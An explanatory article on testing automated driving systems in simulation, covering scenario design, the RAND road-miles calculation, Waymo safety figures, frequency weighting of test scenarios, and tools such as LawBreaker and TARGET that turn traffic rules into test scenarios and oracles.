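# Realistic roads and realistic traffic in simulation tests of autonomous vehicles

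## What a simulated driving test is and why developers rely on it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the set of sensors and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person, either anywhere or only within fixed limits, such as one city in fair weather. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, describes two common designs. A modular system passes information through four stages: sensing, perception (working out which objects are where), planning (choosing a path) and control (turning the path into steering and braking). An end-to-end system converts sensor input directly into driving commands.

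Developers test ADSs on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. Public roads are the most realistic, but testing there exposes the public to an unfinished system. Song and colleagues mention the Uber test vehicle that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In a simulated driving test, the ADS drives a virtual car, called the ego vehicle, on a virtual road with other simulated road users, called actors. A program then evaluates the drive.

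Most simulated tests are scenario-based, meaning the tester picks particular traffic situations and runs the ADS through them instead of letting it drive around until something happens. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) dates the field's shift to this method to 2017. A calculation about road miles had made the alternative look hopeless the year before. In 2019 PEGASUS, a research project on safety assurance, set out the method as a standard procedure.

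### A left turn as a test

In a country that drives on the right, an unprotected left turn is one made at a junction where no green arrow holds back the oncoming traffic. The driver has to choose a gap and turn.

A scenario is a stretch of driving defined by a road, its surroundings, the actors and what they do from start to finish. To test a turn at a junction, for example, the tester first needs a road, say a four-way junction with one lane in each direction. The tester then adds signals and signs, here a plain green light and a speed limit, and anything that affects grip or sight, such as rain, low sun or a parked van. The actors are an oncoming car and a pedestrian about to cross the side street. The ego vehicle is waiting in the junction to turn.

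Testers write scenarios at different levels of detail. Most of the classifications that Zhou and colleagues reviewed use the same three names for these levels: functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words: "the ego vehicle turns left at a green light while a car approaches from the opposite direction and a pedestrian crosses the side street." People can discuss it, but a simulator can't run it. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable parameters, each with a range of values and sometimes a probability for each part of that range. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, so a simulator can run it.

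| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the oncoming car | 10 to 20 m/s (22 to 45 mph) | 15 m/s |
| Its distance from the crossing point at the start | 30 to 120 m | 54 m |
| Lane width | 2.7 to 3.7 m | 3.3 m |
| Friction between tyre and road | 0.3 (snow) to 0.8 (dry) | 0.8 |
| Height of the sun behind the oncoming car | 5° to 60° | 20° |
| Moment the pedestrian steps off the kerb | 0 to 10 s | 9 s |

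Six parameters with ten values each give a million concrete scenarios. Most are uninteresting, and the interesting ones lie close to the boundary between safe runs and collisions, which simple arithmetic can find. If the ego vehicle sets off at once and accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers t² metres in t seconds. If its nose enters the oncoming lane after 6 metres and its tail leaves that lane after 16, it blocks the lane from about 2.4 seconds until 4 seconds after it sets off. An oncoming car that starts 54 metres away and travels at 15 m/s arrives after 3.6 seconds, so the two collide unless one of them brakes. If the oncoming car starts 75 metres away instead, it arrives after 5 seconds, one second after the lane is clear. But if it also travels at 20 m/s, it arrives after 3.75 seconds, and the two collide again unless one brakes. The safe version can also become dangerous if the pedestrian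 steps out at 2 seconds instead of 9, because the ego vehicle may then have to stop with its tail still in the oncoming lane. Testers search over combinations because values that look harmless individually can be dangerous together.

### What the simulator computes

CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a video-game engine, is often used in research. It advances the scene in short steps. If each step is a twentieth of a second, for example, a twenty-second left turn takes 400 steps. At each step, CARLA computes what the ego vehicle's sensors would register. It draws the camera images as a game would and traces the laser pulses of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light) to the nearest surface. The ADS receives these data and returns a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting. A physics model converts those commands into forces on the tyres, then calculates the vehicle's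 new position and speed. The simulator also moves the actors according to the tester's script or model, then checks for collisions before starting the next step.

Testers of a modular ADS can skip the cameras and give the planning module an exact list of objects and their positions. This saves a lot of computation, but the test can't reveal failures in which the perception module misses an oncoming car. An end-to-end system can't take such a list as input, so it needs the full sensor images.

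The tester also needs a test oracle, the criterion for whether the ADS passed or failed a run. For the left turn, "no collision" is the obvious oracle but a poor one by itself, because an ego vehicle that waits in the junction indefinitely would pass. So the tester adds a condition on progress, for instance that the ego vehicle must go when a gap of eight seconds opens. A third condition, based on the duty to yield, might be that the ego vehicle must not force the oncoming driver to brake. Traffic law is one source of such conditions and of whole scenarios.

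### Open and closed loops

An open-loop test takes less effort and needs no simulated motion. The tester feeds the ADS sensor data recorded while a person made the left turn, then compares the path the ADS proposes at each moment with the path the person took. Whatever the ADS proposes, the next image is the one the camera recorded. If the ADS would have set off half a second too early, it receives a small penalty, but the next frame still shows the view from behind the line, where the human driver was waiting. The test therefore doesn't show how the ADS would handle the position its own mistake would have put it in.

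In a closed-loop test, the actions of the ADS change what happens next. If it sets off early, it enters the junction early and has to deal with the consequences. Driving safety depends heavily on recovering from one's own small errors before they accumulate, so closed-loop tests are the more informative kind, and the following sections mostly cover them.

In a closed-loop test, unlike an open-loop one, someone must decide what the oncoming car does when the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it. In log replay, the actors repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the oncoming car in the table comes from a recording in which the human driver waited, the car had no reason to brake, so its replay keeps going and hits the side of the ego vehicle after 3.6 seconds. A reactive actor responds to what the ego vehicle does. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at a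 moderate 3 m/s², after four seconds it has covered 46.5 of its 54 metres. The ego vehicle's tail leaves the lane at that point, so there is no crash.

The ADS does the same thing both times, but it fails with log replay. With a reactive actor, it passes if the oracle checks only for collisions and fails if the oracle also checks whether it yielded when required. A "crash rate in simulation" therefore depends on the ADS, the actors and the oracle, and readers cannot tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

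### The argument from scale

Developers use simulation, even though real roads come with real drivers, because of how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that distance with a short derivation in *Driving to Safety* (published by the research institute RAND in 2016).

Let F be the number of deaths per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F. If each mile is like every other and independent of it, the chance of getting through n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. The tester wants a death-free run so long that a system as dangerous as F would be unlikely to manage it. With a confidence level C, "unlikely" means a chance of 1 − C, so

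(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

For a very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, which leaves

n = −ln(1 − C) / F.

American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles have a death rate no higher than this, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, which makes it about three times the average distance between deaths. The requirement falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence and rises to 422 million at 99%. In Kalra and Paddock's example, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the 275 million miles.

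The 95% means that a fleet no safer than people would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. It is not the probability that the fleet is safer than people.

According to an analysis on the commentary site Driverless Future, the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The formula does require independent events, and two deaths in one car are not independent. But the correction raises the result only from 275 million to 291 million miles.

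A test with no deaths requires the fewest miles. If one death occurs, about 435 million miles are needed to support the 95% claim by the same reasoning. Estimating the death rate, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, takes far more. A count of x deaths has a random spread of about √x, so its relative uncertainty at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. Reducing that to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock point out that a system's safety therefore becomes harder to measure as the system gets safer.

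More common events require far fewer test miles. Police-reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives just under 4 million injury-free miles. The argument from scale is about deaths and other very rare events. It doesn't show that road testing is useless, and Kalra and Paddock themselves call extensive testing on public roads essential.

### What the fleets have driven since

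In 2016, Google had the largest test fleet, with 55 vehicles that had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. That fleet became Waymo, now the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from a little over 220 million in its safety analysis three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). That is about 50 million miles in a quarter, more than twice what the imaginary RAND fleet would drive in a year. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the company had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October, but "autonomous" is a broader term than "without a human driver", so the two totals may not count the same thing.

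Waymo now covers 275 million miles, a distance that looked out of reach ten years ago, in about sixteen months, so the figure no longer shows that such evidence is impossible to gather. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of the 271 million miles, which found 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 841 fewer crashes involving any injury. Independent work generally points the same way. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, summarised in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

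Comparing 271 or 300 with 275 still doesn't prove the matter. Waymo's headline comparison combines fatal and serious-injury crashes, which is sensible because it gives more crashes to count, but the formula uses the death rate. The benchmark of 1.09 is an average over all American roads, including rural highways and roads in winter storms, while Waymo's miles come from five urban areas, with 89% from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo therefore compares itself with human drivers in the same places, which is the right way to judge how its cars do there but much weaker evidence of how they would do in a new city. In the Insurance Institute's study, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, contrary to the trend.

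Thomas (2016) stated the condition in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers during a discussion of the RAND calculation. The miles count, he wrote, if the fleet drives them "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers it is compared with. The derivation above implicitly assumes this when it treats every mile as alike.

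*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on the same list by one of the researchers who later reworked the RAND problem, explains that the calculation also assumes the system doesn't change, so that all the evidence gathered remains relevant. But developers change their software all the time. A new version that shares nearly everything with the old one inherits some of its record, so resetting the count to zero at each release would be too strict, but how much it inherits is a matter of judgement. The researcher proposes asking how much the miles add to the confidence that engineers already had for other reasons, since nobody puts a car on the road without any. That seems the better way to use road miles, and it lets evidence from simulation count as part of what engineers knew beforehand.

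Other developers have less evidence than Waymo. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis have covered 10 million autonomous miles, but it is unclear whether that includes miles with a supervisor on board. Even if it doesn't, and nobody died, the formula would only support a claim of fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 27 times the human rate. A developer that has not launched yet has no driverless record at all, but somebody must decide before the launch whether the car is safe enough. Waymo's evidence came from a service that was already carrying passengers.

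Even a large total provides little evidence about one particular manoeuvre. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sorts crashes into eleven types and sets a human benchmark for each. Over 56 million driverless miles, it found 96% fewer crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, a result summarised in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. That is encouraging for the left turn, but the figure combines turning vehicles with vehicles that cross paths while going straight. It also cannot show what the current software does when a car comes over a crest at 20 m/s with the sun behind it.

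### What simulation saves, and what it gives up

In a simulator, the tester can produce exactly that car as often as needed. An example with invented but plausible numbers shows the gain. Suppose a tester wants to show, at 95% confidence, that the ego vehicle crashes in fewer than one in 10,000 left turns when the gap in the oncoming traffic is tight. By the earlier formula, with runs in place of miles, this requires about 30,000 runs without a crash. If each run lasts twenty seconds, 100 computers simulating in real time finish in under two hours. On the road, if the car makes one unprotected left turn every five miles and one in fifty of those turns involves a tight gap, 30,000 cases take 7.5 million miles. The simulator can also repeat the identical situation with next week's software, which is impossible on the road.

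A tester who uses a simulator loses the natural mix of traffic situations. A car driving around Phoenix meets tight gaps, wide gaps, cyclists and stray dogs as often as they occur there, and the tester doesn't need to know how often that is. In a simulator, somebody has chosen every situation, so the tester has to find the right proportions elsewhere.

Every crash happens in some scenario. Sort all driving into types of scenario so that each stretch belongs to exactly one type. For each type s, let f(s) be the number of times it occurs per mile and p(s) the chance that the ego vehicle crashes in it. The expected number of crashes per mile is then

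R = Σ f(s) × p(s), added up over all types s.

This is bookkeeping and cannot be wrong, as long as the list of types is complete. A developer who estimates risk from simulation computes the same sum from different ingredients: a list of scenarios that a program or a person produced, an assumed frequency g(s) for each, and a crash chance q(s) that comes out of the simulator. Subtract the true sum from the estimated one and the difference falls into four parts:

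- plus Σ g × q, over scenarios in the test set that never occur on the road;
- minus Σ f × p, over scenarios that occur on the road and are missing from the test set;
- plus Σ (g − f) × p, over scenarios that are in both, where the assumed frequency is wrong;
- plus Σ g × (q − p), over scenarios that are in both, where the ego vehicle fares differently in the simulator than it would on the road.

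The last part concerns the simulator's physics and sensors, which interest regulators. Song and colleagues note that the EU's approval rules require manufacturers to validate their simulation tools. The other parts are errors in the set of scenarios, and they would remain even if the simulator's physics were perfect.

Scenarios that cannot happen produce false alarms. An oncoming car that goes from 10 to 25 m/s in one second will hit almost any ego vehicle that has begun its turn, but no ordinary car's tyres have enough grip to accelerate that fast. A road can be impossible too, for instance if the turning lane bends more sharply than a car can steer. Engineers then waste time on failures that no passenger will experience. The indirect harm may be worse. A team that tunes its ADS to survive impossible scenarios can end up with a car that brakes hard whenever another vehicle accelerates slightly,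 and real drivers then run into the back of it.

However, many events that should not happen on the road still can. Carscoops describes video clips from Waymo in which a cyclist rides through a red light into a robotaxi's path and a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car. A tester who excludes every scenario in which a road user breaks the law removes some of the most useful ones.

Missing scenarios leave blind spots. Suppose the tester's junction never has a truck waiting to turn left from the opposite side. On real roads, such a truck hides whatever is coming up behind it in the next lane, and a motorcycle can emerge from there when the ego vehicle is already moving. If the test set has no truck, that term is missing from the sum and the estimate is too low. More runs without a truck do not help, because they add no information about trucks. Blind spots are the hardest of these errors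 to notice. A false alarm shows up as a crash that somebody can examine, but nothing inside the simulation marks a blind spot, so the tester has to find it by comparing the simulation with outside evidence, such as recorded traffic or crash reports.

Wrong frequencies are harder to notice, since each scenario in the set may be realistic on its own. For example, again with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of unprotected left turns on the road have a tight gap and the rest have a wide one. In the test set, 50% have a tight gap, because the tester was looking for difficult cases. The developer has two versions of the software and wants to release the safer one.

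| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million turns with a wide gap | 1 | 3 |
| Crashes per million turns with a tight gap | 100 | 40 |
| Crashes per million turns in the test set (50% tight) | 50.5 | 21.5 |
| Crashes per million turns on the road (2% tight) | 3.0 | 3.7 |

For version A, the sum is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 on the road. In the test set it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5, which is too high by a factor of seventeen. Although the simulator got every crash chance right, the test set also ranks the two versions in the wrong order, so the result can't simply be treated as a worst case. Version B looks more than twice as safe as version A in simulation but is about a quarter more dangerous on the road, because it is slightly worse at the easy turns that make up nearly all of the driving.

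Tight gaps are still worth testing, because without them the tester would need tens of millions of runs to see the difference between the versions. The tester can run dangerous scenarios as often as they like, provided they multiply each result by f/g, the scenario's frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the test set. In the example, each tight-gap run then counts for 0.02/0.5, or one twenty-fifth, and each wide-gap run for 0.98/0.5, or nearly two, which gives the correct road figures. The mix of runs within each type also matters. "Tight" covers everything from a gap that needs care to one that no car can use, and the crash chance for the type depends on how the runs are spread between those extremes.

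Setting the weights requires knowing f. In the example, versions A and B are equally safe when 3.2% of the turns have a tight gap, so the decision depends on whether the true share is 2% or 4%, and it could well be 2% in one city and 4% in another. Watching about 500 left turns at the places in question would be enough to tell 2% from 3.2%. For a type of scenario a thousand times rarer, the same relative precision takes roughly half a million turns. Zhou and colleagues call this difficulty the "curse of rarity", a term from Liu and Feng, meaning that safety-critical events are so scarce in recordings of ordinary driving that they are hard to capture, let alone count. The rarity that made road testing so slow therefore also makes it hard to determine how much each simulated crash should count.

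## How traffic rules are turned into test scenarios

Traffic law is an attractive starting point for testers because it is available without recording any driving, and recordings seldom contain dangerous situations. A scenario generator is a program that produces concrete scenarios automatically, and a traffic-rule-driven generator starts from the text of a traffic law or a driver's handbook.

Researchers use the text of traffic law in two ways. Some use it as the test oracle, taking the scenario from elsewhere and checking the ego vehicle's driving against the law. Others use it as the source of the scenario, so that a program given a sentence about junctions finds a junction and puts cars on it. The second use demands more, because the program has to produce a whole scene and a sentence of law contains very little of what a simulator needs.

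### Law as the test oracle

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) expresses Chinese traffic regulations as formulas and searches for simulated situations in which an ADS breaks them. It tests two versions of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. Earlier tools mostly checked whether the ego vehicle avoided collisions on the way to its destination, which it can do while running red lights.

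Their worked example is Article 38, on traffic lights. Under its yellow-light clause, vehicles already past the stop line may carry on. A program can't compare that sentence with a drive, so Sun and colleagues translated it into a language based on signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The operator G ("always") marks a condition that must hold at every moment of the drive. The operator F ("eventually") marks one that must come true within a stated interval, so F[0,2] means "at some point in the next two time steps". With the variable names spelled out and the arrow read as "if … then", the yellow-light rule becomes two conditions:

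G( yellow light and (at the stop line or in the junction) → F[0,2] speed > 0.5 )

G( yellow light and stop line ahead, within 3.5 → F[0,3] speed < 0.5 )

Speeds are in km/h, so 0.5 effectively separates standing from moving. A car at or past the line must be moving within two steps, and a car just short of the line must stop within three steps.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic-law article gives no time limit for clearing the junction, so they set it at two steps and let users of the tool change it. They also had to choose the three steps for stopping, the distance of 3.5 and the speed that counts as standing still, none of which the article specifies.

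The translation also changes the rule's meaning. The article allows a driver who has crossed the line to continue, but the formula requires it, so a car that waits in the junction violates the formula. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses another LawBreaker formula that makes the same change. Chinese law permits a right turn on red if it hinders nobody, but the formula requires a car that could turn to speed up within a set distance.

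Such choices can decide whether a vehicle passes the test. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, three metres from the line, when the light turns yellow. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s², it needs about 32 metres to stop. A sensible driver would go through, but if the distance in the formula is in metres, going through is a violation. Sun and colleagues describe this half of the rule as applying to a car at a safe distance from the line, but 3.5 metres, which may be safe at walking pace, is too short at 50 km/h.

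### The search for different violations

A tester can also use a formula to list the ways to break it. "Whenever a or b, then c" is violated when a holds without c or when b holds without c. Sun and colleagues wrote a procedure that lists the violations of every formula in this way. For the two yellow-light conditions, it gives three targets: the car stands still at the stop line, stands still inside the junction, or fails to stop before the line. An example of each is worth finding because standing still wastes time, whereas failing to stop can kill someone.

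To steer the search, the program measures how close each run came to each target. With a speed limit of 80 km/h, a car that peaked at 85 scores +5, and one that peaked at 78 scores −2. A score of zero or more counts as a violation. The program starts with 20 random test cases and, for each remaining target, keeps the run that came closest. It then recombines these runs and makes small changes, for example to the actors' speeds and positions or to the weather. After 20 rounds it has run 420 test cases. Software engineers call this automated trial and error fuzzing.

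The formulas matter more here than the search. Sun and colleagues counted 82 possible violations across all the laws they tested. The guided search found about 23 of them per run, and 420 purely random test cases found 20, averaged over three road situations and both versions of Apollo.

The team examined 60 rules on vehicle behavior and could express 57 of them in its notation. The other three, such as a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff, were too vague. LGSVL could support tests for only 24 rules because it lacked railway tracks and arrow signals, among other things. None of the twelve highway rules was included in the tests.

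Apollo violated 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 test cases included both a violation and an accident. The violation didn't necessarily cause the accident in these cases, and another road user may have been at fault in some. The tests also left out perception, because the simulator gave Apollo the exact positions of other road users.

Several violations involved no crash. Apollo drove fast through heavy rain and fog, and it sometimes stood still at a green light. An oracle that checks only for collisions would have missed both. In a more doubtful case, a stationary car blocked the way at a junction when the light turned green, and Apollo waited behind it instead of overtaking. Sun and colleagues list this as a violation of Article 38, but the article only *allows* vehicles to go on green, and a patient human driver might well have waited too.

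Little in the scenes comes from traffic law. A person wrote each starting scenario, choosing the junction and the number of other cars, and the search changed the details. Cars had to stay within lanes or junctions, but obstacles could appear anywhere. Sun and colleagues mention a basketball on the road and a meteorite on a crosswalk.

### Law as the source of the scenario

*TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) aims to eliminate the manual work. Its program turns a sentence from the Texas driver's handbook into a running simulation in CARLA. One example rule requires a driver whose street ends at a through street (one that continues past the junction) to stop and yield to vehicles on the through street.

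The program first gives the sentence to GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. Asked simply to explain the rule, GPT-4 recognised that it describes a T-junction, a word the rule doesn't contain. For the actual conversion, the model also receives the definition of a small scenario language, lists of the terms allowed in it and one solved example. Its task is to fill in the fields of that language. For the through-street rule, a completed form could look like this:

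| Field | Entry | Is it in the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and time | Clear, daytime | No |
| Road type | T-junction | Implied |
| Ego vehicle | Car, turning left, approaching the junction | The turn is not |
| Actor | Car, going forward on the through street | Yes, but not from which side |
| Oracle | Yield | Yes |

A second prompt has the model check its entries against the rule and correct any that don't agree. A third has it replace wording that isn't on the list with the nearest listed term, such as "go straight" with "go forward". Deng and colleagues compared the results with forms they had filled in themselves for 98 rules. With the first prompt alone, the model got every field right for 71 rules. The check raised this to 73, and matching the terms raised it to 90. In some of the remaining errors, the model confused what the ego vehicle is doing with what it should do. A current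 model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but no model can extract details that the rule leaves out, such as the lane width.

The form still has no coordinates, so the program looks for a place on one of CARLA's ready-made maps. It collects points along every lane and links neighbouring points into short routes, each labelled with its direction, its signs and the kind of road it crosses. It discards routes that don't match the form's road fields. It then searches the remaining routes for one where the ego vehicle can carry out its manoeuvre, here a left turn out of the street that ends, and looks nearby for a route where the actor can go forward across the ego vehicle's path. If no pair of routes fits, the program reports that the scenario can't be placed on that map.

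If the language model had entered the labels "intersection" and "go forward", the search would have returned a route straight across a junction. The ego vehicle's street would not end there, so the scenario would test a different rule from the one in the handbook.

Next the program places the ego vehicle one route before the junction, so it has time to reach a steady speed. Its destination is the end of its turn. The actor's starting point and destination are the start and end of its own route. The program writes all this into a script template, sets the weather and starts the simulation. A monitor logs positions, speeds and steering angles, then checks whether the ego vehicle yielded, whether it hit anything and whether it arrived within 60 seconds.

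Deng and colleagues describe no step that makes the two cars reach the point where their paths cross at about the same time. Suppose the actor starts 30 metres before that point, the ego vehicle starts 70 metres before it, and both average 10 m/s. The actor passes the point after three seconds and the ego vehicle arrives after seven, when there is nobody to yield to. Whether a yielding rule is really tested on a given map therefore depends on where the map's designers happened to divide the road.

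### From 98 rules to 217 scenarios

Deng and colleagues arrived at the 98 rules by leaving out those that rely on a picture in the handbook, those about parking and similar matters, and those for people who aren't driving. CARLA could stage only 54 of them, even after the team added railway tracks and more traffic signs. Without these additions, it could have staged fewer than half as many. The program then tried each of the 54 on eight maps and produced 217 scenarios, about half of the 432 possible combinations of rule and map. When the team ran the scenarios, 90% worked normally and the rest stopped with errors, most of which the team traced to bugs in CARLA.

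Four ADSs drove the scenarios. The abstract gives about 700 faults, and the detailed results add up to 750:

| System | Collisions | Timeouts | Rule violations | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 112 | 27 | 95 | 234 |
| MMFN | 70 | 23 | 119 | 212 |
| Auto | 14 | 45 | 104 | 163 |
| LAV | 2 | 70 | 69 | 141 |

LAV has the fewest violations and almost no collisions, but it isn't obviously the best driver, because it often stopped at empty junctions without traffic lights and then ran out of time. Auto had a different advantage. The simulator gave it exact information about its surroundings, so it didn't have to perceive them. Developers confirmed two of the causes the team had identified. That is better evidence that the method is useful than the total number of faults, because one weakness can produce dozens of faults if it recurs on many maps.

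To check whether the scenarios matched their rules, the team showed software engineering students videos of 75 scenarios covering 18 rules. For 50 scenarios, no student chose either of the two lowest ratings, "mostly not match" and "totally not match", and the students considered 23 of these a complete match. Each of the other 25 received at least one of the two lowest ratings. The team found two reasons for the weaker ratings. Wet roads on some maps looked more like roads in shadow, and CARLA's data listed most broken lane lines as solid, so the program had put vehicles beside the wrong kind of line. Agreement among the students was substantial, with a mean kappa of 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the students compared each video with a sentence, so their ratings don't show whether the scenarios resemble real junctions in Texas.

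These figures all come from the 2023 version of the paper. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) published the final version in a journal under a new subtitle, *Traffic Rule-Based Test Generation for Autonomous Driving via Validated LLM-Guided Knowledge Extraction*. According to the conference summary of *TARGET* (2025), the final version covers 284 scenarios from 54 rules, with seven ADSs in three simulators, and reports 610 violations, collisions and timeouts. This total shouldn't be compared with the higher one from 2023, which came from fewer systems and scenarios, because the team may have changed how it counts faults.

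### What the rule text leaves open

Both programs ended up with concrete scenarios, but only a few of the values in them came from the law, and the rest had to come from other sources.

| Left open by the rule | What filled it in TARGET | What filled it in LawBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, lane width, slope, sight lines | The matching place on a CARLA map | The LGSVL map chosen for the script |
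| Where vehicles start and finish | Start and end points of map routes | The script, then the search |
| Speed of the other vehicles | The simulator's control of the actor | The script, then the search |
| Who reaches the junction first | Route lengths and speeds | The search |
| Density of fog | A default of 0.5 | The search |
| How soon a driver must act | Checks written by the team | Time limits chosen by the team |
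| Hesitation, creeping forward, misread signals | Nothing | Nothing beyond changes to scripted movements |

A value left at its default is the same in every scenario. The Texas handbook has rules about leaving more room in bad weather, but a test with one fog setting shows only how an ADS copes with that density. Deng and colleagues left other values to future work. A search instead moves each value towards whatever makes the ADS fail. Neither method takes into account how often a value occurs on real roads. For the risk calculation, the rule indicates roughly which type of scenario to test, but not how often that type occurs or the mix of runs within it.

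The through-street rule specifies only the road topology, meaning how the roads connect, and only in outline. It applies equally to a T-junction at the entrance to a suburban cul-de-sac and to one just past a bend on a fast rural road, though these are very different tasks for a driver. The missing details of road shape are easy to overlook because a CARLA map already includes lane widths and corner radii, so the scenario gets them without anyone choosing them for the test.

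Lawmakers leave out details such as lane widths and waiting times because a rule that specified them would not suit other junctions. They rely on drivers to use common sense in applying the law to each place, which a formula can't do. In *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a formalised rule can still have vague terms and missing numbers. They propose a procedure for evaluating and improving formalised rules for lane changes on freeways.

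### Why rules seldom describe mistakes

A traffic rule defines a violation without distinguishing the different ways a driver can commit it. For example, a driver who pulls out in front of a car on the through street may have looked only to the right, misjudged the other car's speed, or rolled over the line and then hesitated. All three cases violate the same duty to yield, but in a simulation they are three different movements, and an ADS on the through street might cope with one and crash in another.

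A traffic rule also addresses one driver at a time. The through-street rule mentions the driver with priority only as someone to yield to. Real drivers with priority sometimes signal a turn and then go straight on, or slow down to let someone out. TARGET's actor just follows its route because the rule describes no other behavior for it.

LawBreaker's procedure for taking formulas apart produces a list of ways to break a rule, but Sun and colleagues apply it only to the ego vehicle, so it lists mistakes the ADS might make. In principle, a tester could easily reverse this by putting the ego vehicle on the through street and having an actor from the side street break the formula. The tester would then have rule-breaking actors with a clear legal definition, which are useful, as the example of the cyclist at the red light in the previous section shows. This would still not specify how the actor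 fails to yield, how fast it is going at the time or how often this happens.

Besides traffic rules, official texts include penalty schedules, which show what violations the authorities consider serious, and safety manuals, which describe typical causes of accidents. Chi and colleagues gave both to a language model and had it score each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and for frequency. The weight of a violation is the product of the two scores divided by 4. A catastrophic but rare violation (4 and 1) gets a weight of 1, and a moderate but common one (2 and 3) gets 1.5. Their generator then favours scenarios that lead to violations with high weights. It produced violations of all 81 clauses that the team had given it, including some overtaking clauses for which ABLE, an older tool, had found no violations in ten hours.

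The occurrence score is a sensible way to allocate limited computing time, but it isn't a measurement. A police officer, two ADS developers and two test engineers reviewed the weights, and the team compared the scores of several language models. However, models trained on much the same texts can agree on a wrong score. The score also can't be used to convert the test results into a crash rate, because it makes the generator produce more of certain violations and nobody corrects for the excess afterwards.

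### The case for starting from rules

The method's clearest advantage is its pass criterion. A rule such as "stop before the line when the light is red" is specific enough to serve as a test oracle, unlike "drive safely." Many of the numbers in LawBreaker's formulas are debatable, but because they are written down, a critic can change the two steps to four and see which verdicts change. That is harder when the oracle is an engineer's impression of a video.

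Testing against traffic rules also makes failures traceable to specific laws. When Apollo speeds through fog, the report can cite the article it broke, and a regulator can look it up. Regulators are moving in this direction too. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, China presented a method for testing compliance with traffic rules to a UN working party in September 2025. The method has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, and it combines simulation with tests on closed sites and real roads. *Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees et al., 2025) notes that UN and EU regulations already include specified scenarios with acceptance conditions.

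Starting from traffic rules also gives testers control over what happens, whereas with recorded driving they can only select from what was recorded. For example, they can use a rule to generate a level crossing in fog, provided that the simulator has railway tracks. Applying the same rule to eight maps gives eight related tests, and if the ADS fails only one of them, engineers have a clue about the cause.

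Starting from rules also saves the tester work. Deng and colleagues cite an estimate that a tester needs around 260 lines of code to describe one lane-cutting scenario in an existing scenario language. A form like the one for the through-street rule has about a dozen fields, and a language model fills it in. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this automatic reading of rules with a LawBreaker-style search, so that traffic law is both the source of the scenarios and the standard for judging the vehicle's behavior. One language model works out who is present when a violation occurs and what each of them is doing. Another turns this into search conditions, such as where on the map the violation takes place.

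Liu and colleagues also noticed that different traffic laws often apply at the same place. A car approaching a stop line may break the yellow-light rule or the red-light rule, depending only on the signal, so one search can cover both. Their program got Apollo to violate all ten of the Chinese and American rules they tested, taking an average of 5.1 minutes per rule. The best earlier tool found violations of nine, averaging 9.0 minutes per rule. Ten rules is a small sample, and finding a violation quickly does not show that the situation would occur on a real road.

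Finally, testers can use a rulebook to find situations their scenarios miss. For example, 44 of Deng and colleagues' 98 rules have no scenario. But this only reveals missing situations that lawmakers thought worth a rule. A truck can legally stand where it hides a motorcycle, so a test set with a scenario for every rule in the handbook could still omit that situation.

### Keeping the rules and adding realism

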